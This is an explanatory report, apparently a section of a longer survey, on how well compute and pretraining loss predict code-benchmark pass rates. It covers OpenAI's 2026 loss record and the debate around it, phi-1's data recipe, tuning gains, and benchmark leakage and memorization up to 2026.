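Some forecasters first predict loss from compute, then predict the score from that loss. In the Apple comparison, this two-step method's predictions were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points, averaged over benchmarks, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step that grow in the second. The method was designed for multiple-choice tests, where the probability of the listed correct answer is an obvious quantity to track. Programming problems have no equally obvious quantity, because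 each has many correct answers and they aren't listed.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried a similar method on mathematics, using the probability that a model gives to a written reference solution. On grade-school problems, the constants in this law stabilized even when the fitted models had 100,000 times less compute than the target. But its forecasts were about as accurate as those from compute, and the constants were much less stable on competition problems. It remains unclear why one reference solution is so informative when a model could reach the answer in many other ways.

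### The dispute over predictability

Krajewski and colleagues set their results against papers that had called such forecasts unreliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that none of those tasks required a model to generate its answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, an earlier paper from Schaeffer's group, also dealt with multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on these tests depends on how much probability the model gives to each listed wrong answer as well as to the right one. This makes accuracy harder to predict, but that particular problem doesn't affect pass rates on code.

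The group's September 2025 paper is more optimistic, but it tested only mathematics. It used 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH. To forecast the largest Pythia model's single-try pass rate on GSM8K, the fit had to include models within about a factor of 100 of its compute. The error then levelled off at around 10% of the negative log of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 50%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 47% or 54%. With 10,000 samples per problem, the fit had to include models within a factor of about 30.

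These distances are hard to compare with OpenAI's factor of 1,000. OpenAI trained its small models by the same method as GPT-4 and left out problems whose pass rates it couldn't measure, while Schaeffer and colleagues used versions of Pythia saved partway through training. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that sorting or selecting problems may have improved OpenAI's forecasts, and they call for research on this. The evidence for extrapolating code pass rates is good over a few-fold increase with a fixed training recipe, but much weaker over a thousandfold increase.

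A fitted ceiling applies to particular models, trained and tested in a particular way, rather than to the task itself. Schaeffer and colleagues' fit for the Pythia models levels off at a single-try pass rate of about 14% on GSM8K. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the same benchmark, though its prompt included worked reasoning and its training data included some of the benchmark's training problems.

### Loss on code in 2026

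OpenAI had also forecast GPT-4's loss, on code from its own codebase that was not in the training data. It used

L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is a floor, and fitted the curve to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was highly accurate. In November 2026 the company returned to this kind of measurement, when its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued for loss as a shared yardstick between developers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the losses of OpenAI's base models, the models as they stand after pretraining. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of OpenAI code.

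The new plot has dates on its horizontal axis, where the 2023 plot had compute. It doesn't show how much of a lower loss in 2026 would come from larger models, more data or better training methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against training compute.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At these losses, the three models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

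In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record of loss over time. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is so large partly because loss barely changed in the earlier period. It differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

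That long flat stretch is central to the catch-up explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. In gw's account, the steep fall is a one-off, because fixing the problem around March 2026 let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use computing power that had been growing in the meantime. The timing fits, and gw offers this as the hypothesis that alternatives must improve on, without claiming that it is definitely true.

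The alternative is that pretraining research itself has sped up and will keep speeding up. Pachocki's post raises the possibility of an avalanche of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, and Don't Worry About the Vase takes the record as further evidence of accelerating progress. A few models released within a year aren't enough to show whether the faster pace will last. If the catch-up account is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

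Part of the pattern could also be a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that the set of held-out code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may not be real. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one covers the same code with 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% without any change in the model's ability. If uncorrected, this could hide progress in 2024, but it could not by itself produce a fall in 2026 among models that share a tokenizer.

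Broad indexes of model capability show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers proposed that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss is measured one token at a time, so it would miss such differences. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

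Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led the 2020 work on loss and size, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he has reservations about Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. As Lorica (2026) summarizes the objections in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, a limit on loss would give companies a reason to push that stage harder, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

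Pachocki acknowledges in the post that losses are hard to compare between companies and that nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could game the measure. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet could still be extremely capable. They still favour the proposal as part of a wider set of limits.

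Of these weaknesses, omitting reinforcement learning matters most for pass rates. Lorica compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with the later o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

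## Why later models scored far above the size curve, 2023 to 2026

### phi-1 and its exercises

In June 2023 Microsoft Research presented phi-1, a Python model with 1.3 billion parameters that scored 50.6% on HumanEval and 55.5% on MBPP. The straight line through the Codex scores gives about 19% on HumanEval at that size. The model's architecture was ordinary, and *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the result to the training data.

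The phi-1 team started with more than 35 billion tokens of Python from public GitHub code and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Much of this was boilerplate, or functions that make little sense outside their project. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a beginner. A small classifier trained on these ratings selected about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of short exercises with solutions. phi-1 trained on the filtered code and textbooks for about eight passes, or about 40 tokens per parameter, and then on the exercises.

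A 350-million-parameter version of phi-1 shows how much each ingredient added. On unfiltered code, it stalled at 12.2% on HumanEval even after 200 billion tokens, near the 14% that the Codex line gives for its size. Filtering raised this to 17.7% with less than half the training, and the textbooks raised it to 20.1%. The exercises raised it to 45%, and they raised the full-size model from 29% to 50.6%.

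Such a large jump from so little data is suspicious because the exercises have the same form as the HumanEval problems. Gunasekar and colleagues searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both sets and found four matches, all false positives. They then removed every exercise whose code even loosely resembled a HumanEval solution and retrained the model. The most aggressive pruning removed 354,000 of about 880,000 exercises. The table compares the results with StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters.

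| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 after pruning | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 with a similar exercise | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 48 without one | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that phi-1 still beats StarCoder by a large margin. But the margin is six problems, too few to be significant, and phi-1 leads only on problems that resemble the exercises. The two models are about level on the rest. Because StarCoder is 12 times larger, even a tie puts phi-1 well above the old size curve.

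A separate team also wrote 50 deliberately unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers without running them. phi-1 got 52% and StarCoder 51%. Between two models of the same size, 350 million parameters, the small version of phi-1 got 45% and CodeGen's Python model 19%. Training on the exercises also raised the 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1 from 37% to 52% on these problems. Much of the gain therefore carried over to unfamiliar tasks, though phi-1 handled only Python well and did much worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes. It also learned from text written by a far larger model, which its own parameter count doesn't reflect.

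### Scores at a fixed size

phi-1 was an early case of a general rise. The next table gives HumanEval pass@1 for models of similar size. The scores for Code Llama and all the 2024 models come from Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova (2025), in *SwiftEval*, which compares 44 models on HumanEval and on a new benchmark for Swift, Apple's programming language. "Instruct" marks models with further training to follow requests.

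| Year | 1B to 3B parameters | Score | 6B to 7B parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Codex 2.5B | 21.4% | GPT-J 6B | 11.6% |
| 2022 | CodeGen 2.7B | 23.7% | CodeGen 6.1B | 26.1% |
| 2023 | phi-1 1.3B | 50.6% | Code Llama Instruct 7B | 34.8% |
| 2024 | StarCoder 2 3B | 31.7% | StarCoder 2 7B | 35.4% |
| 2024 | Qwen2.5 Coder 1.5B | 43.9% | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 61.6% |
| 2024 | DeepSeek Coder Instruct 1.3B | 65.2% | DeepSeek Coder Instruct 6.7B | 78.6% |
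| 2024 | – | – | Qwen2.5 Coder Instruct 7B | 88.4% |

The table's best score at about 7 billion parameters rose 62 points in two years. On the Codex line, that gain would take nearly seven tenfold increases in parameters. The rise was uneven, as the StarCoder 2 row shows. Some models scored below the line, including Google's PaLM-Coder, which had 540 billion parameters and scored 35.9% in 2022, compared with 43% on the line.

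Testing conditions can account for a few points, but not for a difference of 62 points. DeepSeek Coder Instruct with 33 billion parameters, for example, scored 79.3% in Petrukha and colleagues' comparison and 73% in another from 2024.

### Size when the recipe stays fixed

Size still mattered. Yang and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same trillion tokens, 900 billion of code in seven languages and 100 billion of English web text. They tested four sizes on MultiPL-E, which translates HumanEval into other programming languages.

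| Parameters | Python | Average of five languages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| 1.5B | 19.5% | 17.0% |
| 3B | 22.0% | 21.6% |
| 7B | 34.2% | 32.5% |

Python scores rise by about 18 points per tenfold increase in size and the average across languages by about 20, roughly twice the Codex slope. In a second series, Yang and colleagues placed each program next to its translation in the training data. The average again rose with each increase in size, reaching 33.8%, but Python gained only one problem between 3 and 7 billion parameters, which shows how unreliable a slope based on one language and one small benchmark can be.

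The 7-billion-parameter model in the table scores 34% on Python, while Qwen2.5 Coder, a base model of the same size, scores 62% on HumanEval. That 28-point gap is larger than the 18 points a tenfold increase in size adds within the table, so a different training recipe can raise scores more than ten times the parameters would.

### How much data a code model needs

Recipes differ partly in the amount of data. The largest Codex model was trained on about 8 tokens per parameter. Luo and colleagues, whose 117 training runs gave the loss formula quoted earlier, also trained three larger models. They used the same compute for each, 5.36 × 10²¹ operations, but divided it differently between model size and data.

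| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37B | 127B | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27B | 341B | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34B | 567B | 0.2585 |

The usual rule for ordinary text is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. For code, a model trained on 150 tokens per parameter did better than one trained on 20, despite being almost three times smaller. The more flexible formula had correctly predicted this result, but it had also wrongly predicted that 424 tokens per parameter would beat 20. With one run at each ratio, the experiment shows only that the optimum is somewhere between 20 and 424.

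The differences in loss are under 2%. They explain how a small model can match one several times larger on the same budget, but they are much too small to account for a jump from 26% to 88% on HumanEval.

Luo and colleagues suggest that code needs more data because it is repetitive. A model learns the common patterns early and must then train on much more code to encounter anything new. They think code models have stayed small because good code is scarce and users want fast completions, rather than because larger models stop improving. In their results, adding parameters lowered loss more on code than on ordinary text.

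Yang and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that code benefits more from extra data than from extra parameters. In their fits for all seven languages, the exponent for data (1.13 to 1.35) is larger than the one for size (0.22 to 0.85), whereas Luo and colleagues' simpler formula has 0.30 for data and 0.49 for size. But an exponent gives only the rate at which one part of the loss shrinks, and the gain from doubling data or size also depends on how large that part still is.

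In Luo and colleagues' formula, whether more parameters or more data helps most depends on how much of each a model already has. With 100 billion training tokens, a model of 200 million parameters gains about twice as much from doubling its size as from doubling its data. At 3.8 billion parameters, doubling the data gains about twice as much as doubling the size. Yang and colleagues fitted their laws to models with 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and only 2 to 64 billion tokens. In the middle of that range, at 1.1 billion parameters and 16 billion tokens, Luo and colleagues' formula again gives about twice the gain from doubling the data. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the model sizes and amounts of data each team used. The rest may come from the training data itself, since Yang and colleagues warn that their fitted values may not hold for other collections of code or for models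 above 14 billion parameters.

The paper states that Python has the highest exponents for both size and data, but in its plot Python's fitted size exponent is 0.22, the lowest of the seven languages. Python's supposedly greater benefit from scale is therefore a weak explanation for CodeGen's large gains from Python training.

### What the data contains

The mix of training data matters as well as the amount. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024 and tried to predict each one's benchmark scores from its published design. On HumanEval, guessing the median score for every model gave an average error of 11.8 points. Using the parameter and training token counts reduced the error to 8.1 points, and adding the data mix and architecture reduced it to 6.9.

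Knowing a model's size and number of training tokens thus removes less than a third of the error in predicting its HumanEval score, compared with two-thirds for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The share of code in the training data was among the most useful additional predictors. Models with more than about 20% to 25% code tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on ordinary language tasks. Most architectural choices apart from size mattered little. These are correlations among existing published models, so they don't prove that changing the data mix would change the score.

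Yang and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens each, changing only the shares of the programming languages. With more Python, the Python score rose from 23.2% to 29.9%. That gain of 11 problems could again be chance in a single comparison, but it is in the same direction as the CodeGen results.

English text can partly make up for a shortage of code in training data. Luo and colleagues repeated their 117 training runs with data that was 30% ordinary text. For a given amount of code, adding text lowered the loss on code for very small models but raised it at 0.94 billion parameters.

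### Training after pretraining

A base model continues many kinds of text, and a HumanEval prompt is only one of them. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests and answers. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. The model writes several programs for a problem, tests check them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely.

Training a model to reliably solve problems it now solves only occasionally can raise pass@1 substantially without adding parameters. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems on a single try and 72.3% within 100 tries. If it could reliably solve every problem it solved within 100 tries, its pass@1 would rise by 43.5 points.

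Longer reasoning increases the computation spent on a problem without increasing the model's size. The model writes out intermediate steps, and each extra token takes another pass through the same parameters. It can use these steps to plan, trace an example and fix mistakes before it gives its final program. Because the chance of an error accumulates over the steps of a program, even a modest drop in the error rate per step can raise the pass rate considerably.

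Five base models in Petrukha and colleagues' comparison also appear in a tuned version of the same size.

| Model | HumanEval, base | HumanEval, tuned | SwiftEval, base | SwiftEval, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Code 3B | 32.4% | 59.0% | 9.1% | 10.2% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 44.5% | 56.1% | 26.9% | 28.1% |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 51.8% | 83.5% | 41.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 61.6% | 88.4% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
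| StarCoder 2 15B | 46.3% | 72.6% | 45.5% | 53.6% |

Tuning adds an average of 25 points on HumanEval and 4 on the Swift problems. The models evidently learned something about short Python exercises that helped much less elsewhere.

The gain from tuning also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 models to estimate the best scores that tuned models reach at each level of pretraining compute. Base models were already close to that limit on a test of knowledge but far below it on hard mathematics, where the limit itself kept rising between 2024 and 2025. None of the study's six benchmarks tests code, but a similar pattern is plausible there because a computer can check the answers, as it can in mathematics.

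### Real gains and leaked tests

A score can also rise because the test problems influenced how the model was trained or selected. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, describe three ways this can happen. The training data may contain the problems themselves, since every HumanEval prompt appears at least 43 times on GitHub. It may also contain exercises, generated by another model, that closely resemble the test problems. Finally, developers may keep the version of a model that scores best on the benchmark.

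Filtering benchmark problems out of training data is only partly effective. *The Stack* (2022), which introduced the GitHub collection that phi-1 drew on, reports finding HumanEval problems in every Python subset used for training. Riddell and colleagues still found traces in the collection after a filter had removed matching strings. Renaming a variable is enough to get a copied solution past such a filter.

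To test models on new problems, Matton and colleagues had experienced programmers write 161 of them, the Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP) benchmark that Krajewski and colleagues later used in their forecasts. All 28 models that Matton's team tested scored lower on LBPP than on HumanEval, by up to 43 points. That drop alone doesn't prove contamination, because the programmers had to write problems that a strong model failed. A better test is whether a change in training affects scores on both the old and new problems. When Matton's team added a popular set of 110,000 machine-written coding exercises to one model's fine-tuning data, its HumanEval score rose by 9 points and its MBPP score by 2, but its LBPP score didn't change.

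The same results show that much of the progress was real. Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters solved 2% of LBPP, and Llama 3 with 8 billion solved 27%. On HumanEval the two scored 17% and 62%. The largest Llama 2 model, roughly ten times the size of the 7-billion-parameter one, solved only 10% of LBPP. Size also helped within Llama 3, where the model with 70 billion parameters scored 22 points higher than the one with 8 billion on LBPP and 20 points higher on HumanEval.

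Poor tests can make pass rates too high or too low. HumanEval+ adds tests to the HumanEval problems to catch wrong programs that passed the original tests. On MBPP, some correct programs fail. *MHPP* traces 18.8% of the errors of strong models such as GPT-4 to faulty MBPP problems. For a model that fails 20% of the benchmark, that share would be nearly 4 percentage points, which no improvement in the model could legitimately recover.

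### When the scores run out of room

By late 2024 the best models scored close to the maximum on HumanEval. This flattens the size curve among larger models, as in the Qwen2.5 Coder Instruct family.

| Parameters | HumanEval | SwiftEval |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| 14B | 89.6% | 62.8% |
| 32B | 92.7% | 79.1% |

The largest model scored 4 points higher than the smallest on HumanEval, which is within the noise, but 39 points higher on the Swift problems. Among models under 70 billion parameters, Petrukha and colleagues found a nearly flat trend line on HumanEval, where the correlation between size and score was 0.30, compared with 0.50 on SwiftEval. Small models had the largest drops from HumanEval to SwiftEval, with the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder Instruct falling from 65.2% to 10.8%.

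Petrukha and colleagues see this as a possible sign that models had memorized HumanEval. Their data fits at least as well with many models knowing too little Swift, as suggested by the 86% of failed Swift programs that did not compile. The benchmark has only 28 problems, and its published margins of error, about 4 points, are what one gets by treating all 560 programs per model as independent. Allowing for the choice of problems would more than double those margins, but a 39-point gap within one model family would still be far too large to be noise.

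Two years later, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported direct evidence of memorization. In its test, base models received a few solved examples and one new problem, and kept writing after their answer. Some wrote out other problems from the same benchmark, with the official solutions. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval this way, including a misspelling of "example" in one docstring, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%.

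The first two models scored 100% and 98.8% on HumanEval. Counting every leaked problem as wrong lowers their scores to 3.7% and 25.8%. These are lower bounds, since a model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorized. But the original scores no longer measure ability, and even without leaks, the test couldn't show whether a larger model was better than one that scored 100%.

Models now score close to the maximum on newer benchmarks as well. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real problems in whole software projects, and by September 2026 the top score was 97%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) treats SWE-bench Verified, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as useful only for comparison with earlier work.

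Evaluators of current models have moved to benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE, which test agents that work through long tasks by running commands and editing files. On 89 DeepSWE tasks, slight changes to the requirements or starting code lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changed tasks may be somewhat harder, but part of the drops probably reflects training aimed at the familiar versions.

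Test content from these benchmarks seems to have leaked too. On 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appear only in the hidden tests, according to an automatic judge. For its predecessor, Kimi K3, the count was one.
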